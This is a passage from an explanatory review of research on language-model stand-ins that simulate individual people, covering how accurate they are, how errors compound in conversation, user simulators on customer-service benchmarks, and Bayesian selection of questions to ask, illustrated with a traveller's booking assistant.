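The games are the part of the study most like booking a flight, because participants made choices that could cost them money. No participant said in the interview how they would play, and Opus found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

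### Distortions across a group

Stand-ins can also misrepresent the pattern of answers across a group. Park and colleagues measured eight such distortions that earlier researchers had reported. In the table, the "people" column gives the value for the real participants. The last column shows how much the richer material reduced the gap between the demographic stand-ins and the real participants, as a share of that gap.

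| Distortion | Demographics | Survey and interview | People | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the average answer, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Mismatch in how often people choose each answer, in answer steps | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Correlation between pairs of questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
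| Share of variation along a single dimension | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
| Correlation between attitudes and political ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Closeness to the choice that earns most money | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

The survey and interview together closed a median of 53.5% of the gap, and the fine-tuned model closed 69.3%. Neither fully removed any of the distortions.

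Several of the rows describe stand-ins that are too consistent. Real people hold some opinions that don't follow from their politics. The demographic stand-ins tied attitudes to ideology more than twice as strongly as the participants did, so a stand-in given how Ana votes would rely on it too much when predicting her other opinions.

The second row is variance compression, which means that stand-ins differ from one another less than the people they imitate do. It does most harm to people with unusual preferences. Suppose the average traveller accepts 80% of connections and Ana accepts 30%. If her stand-in keeps only 70% of that 50-point distance from the average, it will accept 45%. If it keeps half, it will accept 55% and start booking connections by default. For a traveller who accepts 78%, the same compression would shift the stand-in by at most one point. Real stand-ins may do worse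 than this example, which assumes that they have put everyone in the right order.

Compression does not automatically go away as models improve. Park and colleagues found little of it in demographic stand-ins running on GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o predicted individual answers less accurately than Opus.

The last row is hyper-rationality, the tendency of stand-ins to choose more rationally than people do. It was the only distortion that the richer material did not reduce. Fine-tuning did not reduce it overall either, and instead made the stand-ins too generous.

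Stand-ins built from demographic data agreed with a generic simulation on 75% of answers and with the actual person on only 61%. Those built from the survey and interview were closer to the person than to the generic simulation, agreeing with the person on 73% of answers and with the simulation on 64%.

### Twin-2K-500 and nineteen new studies

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used only questionnaires and published the data. Its 2,058 American participants spent an average of 2.4 hours in total on four sessions in early 2025. The questions covered demographics, personality, mental ability and economic preferences, and included replications of 16 classic experiments on biases in judgement. The researchers built each stand-in from a participant's other answers and had it predict that person's responses to the experiments. The last session repeated the experiments to measure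 how consistently participants answered.

The stand-ins were about 72% accurate, which is 88% of the consistency people showed when retested. These figures give credit for answers that are close, so they are not comparable with Park's, which count exact matches. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, note that the original study did not test stand-ins built from demographics alone, and that the stand-ins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects seen in people. The experiments were also famous, so the language model's training data may have included descriptions of them.

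Peng and colleagues, who included most of the original team, then invited the same participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 people took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes on subjects such as hiring algorithms, luxury goods, privacy and the sharing of misinformation. GPT-4.1 stood in for each participant and answered the same questions, with the person's full set of earlier answers in its prompt.

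| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 62.9% | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.197 |

Hundreds of extra answers raised accuracy by 0.2 points over demographics, which is within the range of chance. They did raise the correlation, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. (The generic prompt scored slightly above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.)

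Stand-ins can correlate better with the people they imitate without being more accurate. Suppose Ana rates a trip 2 out of 7 and her sister rates it 4. If their demographic stand-ins both say 3, each is off by one. Stand-ins with more information might say 3 and 5, which are also off by one but correctly show that Ana likes the trip less. That order would help a company choose which sister to send an advertisement, but Ana's assistant is acting for her alone, so it needs to get her rating right.

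Changing the setup made little difference. The researchers tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the best correlation, 0.232, came from making GPT-4.1's answers less random. They also trained a standard statistical model on the same personal records plus up to 650 other people's answers to each target question. Its correlation stayed below 0.29, so part of the problem may be that the records contain little about the topics covered in the new studies.

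#### Five ways the stand-ins went wrong

Peng and colleagues describe five distortions, several of which also appear in Park's list.

The stand-ins were too generic. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. With all answers converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the stand-ins' answers differed by an average of 0.252 from those of the person they imitated, but by only 0.175 from those of the generic simulation.

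The stand-ins also relied on stereotypes. The average distance between a full stand-in and one built from the same person's demographics was just 0.132. A stand-in built from 500 of Ana's answers would still behave much like one built from little more than her age, education and politics.

The stand-ins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, and moderate politics and religious attendance. Park and colleagues found similar gaps but reduced some of them. The difference in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups was 7.9 points when the stand-ins used demographics and 5.2 points when they used the survey and interview. Participants' own consistency on retest also differed by 5.2 points, so the remaining gap may reflect how consistently people in each group answer.

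Some of the stand-ins' opinions came from the underlying model rather than from the people they imitated. They expressed more trust in other people, more acceptance of hiring by algorithm, and less concern about targeted advertising than their human counterparts did. A stand-in that is less concerned about targeted advertising than Ana is might agree to share her travel data when she would refuse.

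The stand-ins were also too well informed and too rational. They tended to answer factual questions perfectly, and they did not show two well-known effects in which an extra option changes how people choose between the others. They did show a strong bias towards the default in a classic experiment on default options, but not in a new experiment on the same effect. Peng and colleagues think the model probably knew the published result. A stand-in for Ana could therefore reproduce famous human quirks without reproducing hers.

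### The item-mean critique

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain why stand-ins can score well overall and still tell people apart badly. They separate a person's answer into four parts:

answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

The item mean is people's average answer to the question. Suppose travellers give a €90 flight with a stop in Frankfurt an average of 5 out of 7. Ana rates most connections a point lower than other people, which is her person signal. She also had a bad experience in Frankfurt and takes off another point, which is her person-by-item signal. That gives a rating of 3. Noise is whatever would change if someone asked her again, such as the effect of a tiring day.

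A stand-in can score well just by predicting how people answer on average. To test whether it also captures how individuals differ from that average, Ahn and colleagues subtract the item mean from both the real answers and the predictions, then square the correlation between the remainders. They call the result de-meaned *R*². Perfect predictions would score 100%, and a stand-in that predicted only the average answer to each item would score about zero.

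They applied this measure to four public data sets, using stand-ins that earlier researchers had built. They also compared the stand-ins' accuracy with that of a baseline that predicts each person's answers by averaging other people's.

| Data set | Stand-in accuracy | Item-mean accuracy | De-meaned *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng's 19 studies | 75.8% | 76.9% | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7% | 75.6% | 5.3% |
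| A 2016 US election survey | 75.3% | 76.6% | 10.8% |
| 40 social science studies | 71.4% | 73.3% | 1.8% |

The average answer predicted people's responses better than the stand-ins did every time. The accuracy of the average answer explains why two studies of the same stand-ins reached such different conclusions. Toubia and colleagues compared accuracy with retest consistency. Ahn and colleagues calculate that the stand-ins' accuracy was 89.0% of retest consistency, while the average answer's was 92.6%. Peng and colleagues correlated answers across people, and knowing the average answer doesn't raise that correlation.

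The comparison is somewhat unfair to the stand-ins because the baseline uses real people's answers to the exact question. The prompted models never saw those answers, and an assistant will not have them when Ana faces a new choice. A stand-in that came close to the average answer without such data could still help a company plan a survey. But the result shows that 75% accuracy on these questions is no evidence that a stand-in has captured anything specific to the person it imitates.

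#### How much there was to learn

Ahn and colleagues used the repeated questions in Twin-2K-500 to check whether scores were low because people answer inconsistently. They found that 61.2% of the variation around the item means was stable between sessions and the rest was noise, so most of what the stand-ins missed was predictable in principle.

Most of the stable part, 54.8 of the 61.2 points, came from reactions to particular questions (the person-by-item signal). The person signal accounted for only 6.4 points. If travel preferences resemble these survey answers, learning that Ana generally dislikes connections would capture a small part of what sets her apart, and her stand-in would also need information about which connections she minds.

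The stand-ins recovered about a tenth of the person-by-item signal. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%.

Fine-tuning made the stand-ins' answers more varied but less faithful to the individuals they imitated. When Peng and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, the spread of its predictions rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%, which reduced variance compression. However, the person-by-item signal it recovered fell from 4.3% of the variation around the item means to 1.7%.

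Researchers seldom check for this problem, so it is easy to miss. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 studies that used simulated answers. Only six compared them with individual people's answers across several questions, and none of the six included the average answer as a baseline. One of these is the 2024 version of Park's study. The revised version includes the modal-answer baseline, and stand-ins given an interview or survey beat that baseline by a wide margin.

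### Why richer descriptions helped in one study and not the other

Park and colleagues found that replacing demographics with a survey and an interview added 12.4 points of accuracy, while Peng and colleagues found that replacing them with 500 answers added 0.2. The studies used different models, scoring and material.

The choice of model probably explains little of the difference. When Park and colleagues used GPT-4o, the survey and interview still added 12.1 points. The newer model made every kind of stand-in more accurate, but it hardly changed how much the richer material helped. Peng and colleagues also got no better results from newer models than from GPT-4.1, but they did not test Opus 5.5, so the model may still account for some of the difference.

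Scoring explains more of the difference between Park's and Peng's results. Park counted exact matches, while Peng measured distance on a scale where random answers already scored 62.9%, which leaves less room for improvement. Other measures show a larger benefit in Peng's data. With the full set of answers, the correlation across people rose from 0.145 to 0.197, and de-meaned *R*² doubled from 2.2% to 4.4%, which is still low.

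Scoring doesn't explain Park's result either, because knowing the average answer to each question would not have lifted the stand-ins above the modal baseline. Park and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.64 between predicted and real answers on survey questions with ordered options. The method they used estimates the correlation between underlying attitudes, which tends to be higher than an ordinary correlation. If they calculated it across people for each question, as is usual with this method, the gap between 0.64 and Peng's 0.197 is too large for the choice of method alone to explain.

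The most likely explanation is that Park's material matched the questions more closely than Peng's. Park's survey-based stand-ins predicted some answers to the General Social Survey from other answers to the same survey. Opus judged that those other answers stated or implied the answer being predicted 55% of the time. Peng's stand-ins had to predict opinions about hiring algorithms from personality scales and reasoning tests.

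Within each data set, stand-ins also did better on questions that their source material was more informative about. In Park's study, the interview transcripts improved predictions of survey answers but not of behavior in the economic games, which the interviews barely touched on. The people and the model were the same in both cases. In Twin-2K-500, the stand-ins recovered 13.4 points of the person-by-item signal on ten questions about support for government policies, and 0.4 points on the other 29 questions outside that task, though both sets had about the same amount to recover. The records included each person's party and ideology, which are much more informative about policy views than about answers to, say, a probability puzzle.

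The language model may also fail to use information it has. Ahn and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on the records used to build the stand-ins and on other people's answers to each target question. Its de-meaned *R*² in Twin-2K-500 was 15.4%, compared with 5.3% for the language model. Some of that advantage comes from the other people's answers, so the gap doesn't measure how much information the language model failed to use.

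For Ana's assistant, the subject of the material therefore matters more than the amount. Park and colleagues advise against collecting a long interview about fashion to predict someone's exercise habits, and a two-hour life story may be just as poor a guide to Ana's layover preferences. A few of her real choices between fares would probably help more. Her earlier answer about the same trip would be better still, but no such answer exists for behaviour she hasn't expressed.

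## How stand-ins behave over a whole conversation

In a conversation, unlike in a questionnaire with fixed questions, each reply a stand-in gives changes what the other party says next. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of models that predict how a situation will change, treats accuracy on a single step and consistency over many steps as separate things to test.

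Suppose Ana's stand-in is arranging a trip with a booking assistant. The assistant offers a connection in Frankfurt, and the stand-in accepts, though Ana would have refused. The assistant then asks which seat she wants on the Frankfurt flight. Ana's records contain no conversation in which she agreed to connect in Frankfurt, so the stand-in has no example of how she would answer and is more likely to answer as the underlying model would by default.

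### How small errors add up

If a stand-in has an independent 2% chance at each turn of departing from what Ana would do, it gets through 30 turns without a departure 55% of the time (0.98³⁰). At 5% per turn, that falls to 21%. The best stand-ins in Park's survey study matched people's exact answers 75% of the time. Many turns in a conversation are easier to predict than a survey answer, since almost anyone would give their name when asked, but matching Ana on 98% of turns would still be hard.

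The cost of a departure depends on what happens afterwards. Researchers in imitation learning, which trains machines to do a task by copying an expert's recorded actions, worked this out for cars and video games. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost of using the imitator instead of the expert can grow with the square of the task's length:

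extra cost ≤ *e* × *T*²

*T* is the number of steps, each step costs at most 1, and *e* is the imitator's error rate in the situations the expert got into. The square appears because a longer task gives the imitator more chances to make its first mistake and leaves more steps for that mistake to spoil.

If one departure spoils its own turn and every later one, a departure rate of 2% per turn spoils about one turn on average in a 10-turn conversation and 7.7 in a 30-turn conversation. Tripling the length therefore increases the damage more than sevenfold. If each departure affected only its own turn, the averages would be 0.2 and 0.6. Real conversations fall somewhere in between, because the assistant may summarise the booking before paying for it, which gives the stand-in a chance to correct the departure.

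A low *e* can therefore be misleading, because researchers measure it on conversations that the real person steered, and the stand-in's own replies soon change where a conversation goes.

### Correcting the imitator where it goes wrong

The obvious remedy is to collect data from the situations the imitator actually reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this into a procedure called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". Applied to Ana, it would work like this:

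1. Record Ana planning some trips with the assistant, and train a stand-in on what she said in each situation.

2. Let the stand-in talk to the assistant by itself, and save every situation it gets into.

3. Show Ana those situations and ask what she would have said in each one.

4. Add her answers to all the earlier data and train a new stand-in on the whole collection.

5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a number of rounds, then keep the version that does best on a separate test.

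In the Frankfurt conversation, Ana would see the question about seats and might reply that she never wanted that flight. The next stand-in would then have an example of how she gets out of a booking she dislikes. Her own conversations go too well to include one. Early stand-ins make so many mistakes that they can end up in situations no later one will reach, so the procedure also lets the expert take some of the turns in step 2. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest version of the procedure, in which the expert acts only in the first round, often worked best.

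DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game, where the expert was a human, and at playing *Super Mario Bros.*, where the expert was a planning program.

Their guarantee for the resulting imitator is

extra cost ≤ *u* × *T* × *ε* + a constant

Here *ε* is the error rate of the best single imitator in hindsight, averaged over the situations reached in all the rounds, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. When *u* doesn't depend on the length of the task, the extra cost grows in proportion to *T* instead of *T*².

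The size of *u* depends on whether the expert can recover from a mistake. If Ana can still say that she wants the direct flight, she can correct the mistake in a message or two, but if the stand-in has already bought a nonrefundable ticket, nothing she says later will undo it. In the worst case, *u* is as large as *T*, and the bound is no better than for plain copying. If all that matters is whether each reply matches the one Ana would have given at that point, *u* is at most 1.

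The guarantee also requires enough rounds, roughly in proportion to *u* × *T* if each round has unlimited data, and more if data is limited. It assumes that the training loss is convex. A neural network's loss generally isn't, so the theorem is only a guide for a stand-in built on a language model. *ε* may also be much larger than the 2% measured on Ana's own conversations if the model can't learn how she behaves in unusual situations.

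The main practical drawback is how much of Ana's time this takes. Ten rounds with one 30-turn conversation each would require 300 answers from her, all about situations she didn't get herself into, and the procedure works only if she answers carefully.

### When plain copying is enough

For more than a decade, researchers took the square of *T* as a reason to prefer methods like DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain copying can avoid it. They studied copying with the log loss, the same loss that developers use to fine-tune language models on a person's writing. With high probability, they found,

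extra cost ≤ 8*R* × log(2*P*/*δ*) ÷ *n*

In this formula, *n* is the number of complete recordings of the expert, *P* is the number of candidate imitators that training chooses among, *δ* is the chance that the guarantee fails, and *R* is the most a whole run can be worth. The length of the task affects the bound only through *R*. If every turn can be worth up to one point, *R* equals the number of turns, *T*, and the bound grows in proportion to *T*. If only the final booking matters, the bound doesn't depend on the length.

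This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell, who took the error rate per step as given. Foster and colleagues asked how low training can bring it. Their proof looks at whole runs and limits the chance that the imitator departs from the expert anywhere in one. For that chance to stay the same in longer runs, the error per step has to fall, and they show that it does under certain conditions:

- The expert always does the same thing in the same situation.
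- One of the candidate imitators behaves exactly like the expert.
- The imitator uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do, so that a longer task doesn't add more to learn.

Ana meets only the last of these. Her stand-in has access to what her profile records but not to her mood or how well she slept, so her choices look partly random to it. When an expert's choices are partly random and every turn counts, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of the conversation's length, and asking the expert for corrections can't prevent this in general. This growth can be avoided if no single action changes the eventual total by much.

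There is also no guarantee that a language model can represent Ana exactly. Foster and colleagues show that when training only counts wrong actions, an imitator's unavoidable error can still worsen its performance by an amount that grows with *T*². That amount doesn't grow with *T*² when training uses the log loss and the unavoidable error is measured more strictly.

Their experiments met the conditions by design, since the imitator was a neural network with the same structure as the expert it copied. Making a simulated figure walk for longer, or an Atari game last longer, hardly affected how well the imitator did. The imitator did worse with longer strings on a text task that required closing a series of open brackets in the right order. The researchers attribute this to the expert's rule becoming more complex as the strings grew. Conversations may resemble the bracket task more than the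 walking task, because a late reply can depend on anything said earlier.

Corrections from the expert can still help for reasons unrelated to length. Foster and colleagues built a two-step task in which the expert's first action is very hard to imitate but its second is easy. An imitator that only has recordings must learn the hard first step, but one that can ask for corrections may get that step wrong and learn to repair it at the second. They call the example somewhat contrived, but imitating Ana may be similar. It could take thousands of messages to learn to predict how she opens a conversation about travel, and only a few to learn that she always cancels an overnight stop.

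### Simulators and people on the same tasks

None of these theorems gives the error rate of an actual simulated user. Two studies published in 2026 measured how simulators differ from people over whole conversations. Both used τ-bench (tau-bench), a set of customer-service tasks in which an AI agent has to change a flight booking or handle a return while following company rules. A language model normally plays the customer.

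In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers talking to an AI agent. Three separate groups covered all 165 tasks, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2, so any difference in the conversations came from the customer.

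#### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combined their results into the User-Sim Index, a score from 0 to 100 that averages six components. Four of them describe how the customer writes. For each feature, such as the share of messages containing a polite word, software compares the simulator's average *M* with the human average *H*:

score = 100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) ÷ (*M* + *H*)

A stand-in scores 100 on a measure when its average equals people's. OpenAI's GPT-4o used a polite word in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% of people's, and scored 48. Messages of three words or fewer made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0% of people's, for a score of 7.

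For the fifth component, the researchers sorted tasks into five levels of difficulty and compared how often the agent succeeded with the simulator and with people at each level. The average gap, weighted by the number of tasks, is the calibration error, and the score is 100 minus that error in percentage points. The sixth component compares participants' ratings of the agent after each conversation with a language model's ratings of the same conversations. The score is higher when the average difference is smaller.

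| Component | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style, such as length and politeness | 87.4 | 45.1 | 44.1 | 30.8 |
| How much information they give, and when | 97.9 | 86.6 | 67.1 | 50.8 |
| Questions, doubt and certainty | 88.0 | 74.5 | 48.9 | 56.8 |
| Frustration and changes of approach | 93.5 | 87.6 | 45.3 | 80.0 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 89.9 | 86.0 |
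| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 75.1 | 67.4 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 61.7 | 62.0 |

The "people" column shows how closely the groups of participants match one another. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators. All of them did badly on style, where the best score was 60.8.

More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, well above the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 31 models tested did not include Claude Opus 5.5, which Park's revised study used, so it is unclear how the latest models would do.

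The index compares averages, so it can miss differences between individual customers, as a population model's totals can. A simulator that was polite in 15% of every customer's messages would get a perfect score for politeness, even if most real customers were never polite.

#### Customers who are too easy to serve

The simulators were polite and usually told the agent everything it needed at once, while people gave details when asked. In one task, the participant typed only a name and postcode, ran into an error, and needed eight turns to return an air purifier. GPT-4o, simulating the user, wrote full sentences and finished in three turns.

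People and simulators also reacted differently when something went wrong. In one airline task, the agent brought up the wrong reservation, and the participant bluntly refused it, repeating "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised for not knowing the right one and asked the agent to add three bags to a reservation that the agent had just said was for another route. The agent went ahead with the bags and the simulated customer then confirmed them, which shows how one reply shapes the next. Zhou and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how common such cases are.

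Across all conversations, GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people. The researchers counted phrases like "on second thought" anywhere in a conversation, without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake, so the figure is only a rough measure of how forgiving the simulator was.

The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Most general-purpose models used as simulators made the agent look better than it was. An assistant tested only on these simulators might fail with Ana, who leaves things out and loses patience.

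The four models trained specifically to imitate users, including UserLM-8b, had the opposite effect and lowered the agent's success below the human level. Naous and colleagues had regarded assistants' lower success with UserLM-8b as a sign of realism. Zhou and colleagues instead attribute the lower success to the models' trouble following complicated role-playing instructions. UserLM-8b's low index supports this explanation, at least for customer service, where the model sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the service agent.

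Instructions to behave more like a person didn't solve the problem. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But expressions of doubt rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. The calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29, and the index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. Telling Ana's stand-in to be curt could have similar side effects.

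The human data has limits too. Participants were all in the United States. They were also acting out someone else's request, so they may have been less persistent than customers with their own money at stake. The researchers also used GPT-5 to remove conversations in which participants played their part badly. In a check on 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher considered acceptable. If those 6 were unusually terse or confused, the filter made the human sample look more orderly than people are.

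### Which people the simulators fit worst

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used only the retail tasks but recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They first varied the model that played the customer, keeping GPT-4o as the agent. Over 115 tasks, the agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer could therefore raise the agent's score by almost 9 points just by changing the simulated customer.

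For the human comparison, the researchers chose 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. A task's level was the number of times the agent had succeeded in five attempts with GPT-4o as the customer. Each participant did four tasks, and most groups had about 40 participants. At each level, the researchers measured the gap between the agent's success rate with simulated customers and its success rate with people. They then averaged the gaps, weighting each by the number of human attempts, to get the calibration error. As in the User-Sim Index, a lower calibration error is better.

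| Group | Agent's success rate | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

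Among participants aged 18 to 34, the simulator was the best guide to speakers of Standard American English and the worst to Indian participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The agent was also less successful with AAVE speakers than with speakers of Standard American English, and this gap remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. The gap was largest among people over 55, at almost 19 points, though that age group included only 22 AAVE speakers. The agent's success did not differ significantly between countries.

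Everyone in the Standard American English group was White and everyone in the other group was Black, so the study can't show that dialect itself caused the difference. A stand-in for someone whose English differs from the model's usual output may need more of that person's own messages, but the study couldn't test this because no participant had a personal stand-in.

Part of the calibration error would arise even with a perfect simulator. The researchers sorted tasks into difficulty levels by the results of five simulated runs. If the agent succeeds at a task one time in ten, it will fail all five runs 59% of the time, and will then appear to do better with people than the simulator predicted. This probably explains some of the gap at the hardest level, where the agent never succeeded with the simulator but did with 30.8% of American participants. It can't easily explain the differences between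 groups, because all of them faced the same 18 tasks.

As in Zhou's study, the simulated customers were too polite, with polite words in 39.2% of their messages compared with 19.9% of people's. They also asked questions about twice as often as people did. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and judged who was at fault. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the human ones, while the customer alone was at fault in 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. People misread their instructions or followed only part of them. A developer who relied on simulated customers would therefore spend too much effort on the agent's mistakes and too little on helping it handle the customer's.

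Changing the simulator's prompt gave mixed results. Asking for less politeness lowered the calibration error for Indian and Kenyan participants and for speakers of African American Vernacular English, but raised it for Nigerian participants and speakers of Standard American English. It also changed the difficulty level of 11 of the 18 tasks. Giving the simulated customer a typical name and a home city improved the fit by 7.9 points for Indian participants but worsened it by 8.6 points for Kenyan participants.

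### Testing a stand-in for one person

Both studies simulated generic users. Participants acted out goals the researchers had written, and the simulators received those goals but no record of how any particular participant talks or makes choices. The results therefore don't show how far a detailed profile or training on someone's messages would correct a language model's habits when it plays a customer, or for how many turns Ana's stand-in would keep acting like her.

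Measuring whether a stand-in's errors compound would take two kinds of test. In the first, the stand-in reads the start of one of Ana's real conversations and predicts her next message. Repeating this at every turn gives *e*, the error rate in situations that Ana's own messages led to. In the second, the stand-in plans the same trip with the same assistant from beginning to end. If it predicts her next message well but books trips she would refuse, its errors are compounding.

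The second test is harder to score, because once the conversations diverge there is no message of Ana's to compare with the stand-in's. Researchers could compare the final bookings, or ask her what she would have said in the stand-in's conversation, as in DAgger. They would also need to retest Ana, since two of her own conversations might end with different flights.

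## Using stand-ins to choose what to ask the person

Correcting a stand-in takes answers from Ana, and she will answer only so many questions. A developer can use stand-ins to decide which questions to ask her. The usual method is to keep several stand-ins, each a different guess about what Ana is like, and have each predict how she would answer a possible question. There is little reason to ask the question if they all predict the same answer, but if they disagree, her answer shows which guesses are closer to the truth.

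Asking poor questions can be worse than asking none. PrefDisco is a benchmark that tests whether models can find out how a user likes things explained. When leading models could ask about preferences, their final reply suited the user less well than a generic one in 29% of attempts, according to *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026).

### Measuring how much an answer would tell

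Suppose the assistant has three candidates for Ana and considers them equally likely. The thrifty candidate takes almost any connection that saves money, the direct candidate avoids almost every connection, and the flexible candidate decides trip by trip. The assistant could ask whether she would spend five hours in Frankfurt to save €150, or whether she would rather leave at 10:00 than at 11:00 for the same price. The table gives each candidate's probability of saying yes.

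| Candidate | Five hours in Frankfurt | Leaving at 10:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Thrifty | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Flexible | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Direct | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Averaged across the candidates, the odds are even on both questions. The assistant is unsure about Frankfurt mostly because it doesn't know which candidate is right. It would be just as unsure about the departure time even if it knew the right candidate, so asking about that would teach it nothing about Ana.

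Expected information gain measures the difference, in bits:

gain = *H*(average prediction) − average of *H*(each candidate's prediction)

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question with probability *p* of a yes,

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This is 1 bit when *p* is 0.5 and zero when the answer is certain. For the Frankfurt question, the average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit. The candidates' individual predictions have entropies of 0.47, 1 and 0.47, which average 0.65, so the gain is about 0.35 bits. For the departure time question, both figures are 1 bit, so the gain is zero.

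Once Ana answers, Bayes' rule changes how much weight each candidate gets:

new weight = old weight × probability the candidate gave to her answer ÷ total

The total is the sum of the same product over all the candidates, so the new weights add up to 1. If Ana refuses the Frankfurt trip, the thrifty candidate's weight falls from 33% to 7%, the flexible one stays at 33%, and the direct one rises to 60%. The predicted chance that she would accept another trip of this kind drops from 50% to 29%. A second question of the same kind would now provide only 0.22 bits of information, so the assistant may do better to ask about something else.

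The gain holds only on average, and a single answer can mislead the assistant. Ana accepts 30% of connections. If the assistant happens to ask about one she would accept, its estimate of the chance that she accepts similar trips rises to 71%, which is further from the truth than before. It needs several answers for such errors to average out.

### How much good questions can save

Branwen argues in *Guardian Angels* that well-targeted questions can reduce error exponentially fast, far faster than random sampling. For example, suppose Ana accepts a five-hour layover whenever it saves her more than some fixed amount between €0 and €320. Asking about €160 halves the range whatever she answers, and asking about the middle of the remaining range halves it again. Five such questions narrow the range to €10, while five questions about random amounts would narrow it to about €91 on average.

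Real preferences are more complicated. Ana's threshold changes with her mood and the purpose of the trip, and the assistant also has to learn her preferences about luggage, departure times and airlines. Developers have to measure how much a good choice of questions saves in practice.

### A robot that asks about the fridge

Wang, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *APRICOT*, applied the method to a robot that puts groceries in a fridge. The user shows it twice where things go, but two demonstrations fit many different rules. Someone who puts apples and grapes on the top shelf may want all fruit there, or may just want fruit kept together. APRICOT works out which rule the user has in mind as follows:

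1. A language model writes rules in plain English that fit both demonstrations. The system keeps five of them as candidates and gives each the same weight.

2. For every pair of candidates, a language model writes two yes-or-no questions about how the two rules differ, which makes 20 questions.

3. A language model plays a user who follows each rule and answers each question. How strongly it favours "yes" over "no" supplies the probability for the formula.

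4. The robot asks the question with the highest expected information gain and updates the weights with Bayes' rule.

5. It stops when one plan for filling the fridge scores nearly as well as the best plan on average across the candidates, taking their weights into account.

The language models do all of this work in about ten minutes, before the first question is asked. Choosing each question then takes a few milliseconds.

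Wang and colleagues tested the questioning on 100 computer-generated cases. A language model that knew the true rule played the user.

| Method | Cases with the right rule |
|---|---|
| Guess from the demonstrations, ask nothing | 35% |
| Language model decides what to ask and when to stop | 39% |
| The same, but given APRICOT's five candidates | 43% |
| APRICOT | 58% |

The methods that scored 43% and 58% had the same candidates, so the 15-point difference must come from how they chose questions and used the answers. APRICOT also asked 2.15 questions on average, 46% fewer than the language model with the same candidates.

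It still failed in 42 cases. In 11 of them, none of the five candidates matched the true rule. In nine, the simulated user gave a wrong answer, and in six, the role-playing model misestimated the probabilities. Most of the other failures came from misunderstandings, such as whether a tomato is a fruit, and from errors in scoring plans.

With the most complicated rules, asking many questions lowered accuracy. Wang and colleagues attribute this to mistakes in the language models' answers. Each answer updates the candidates' probabilities through Bayes' rule, so a wrong answer shifts probability to the wrong candidate.

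### Finding candidates worth comparing

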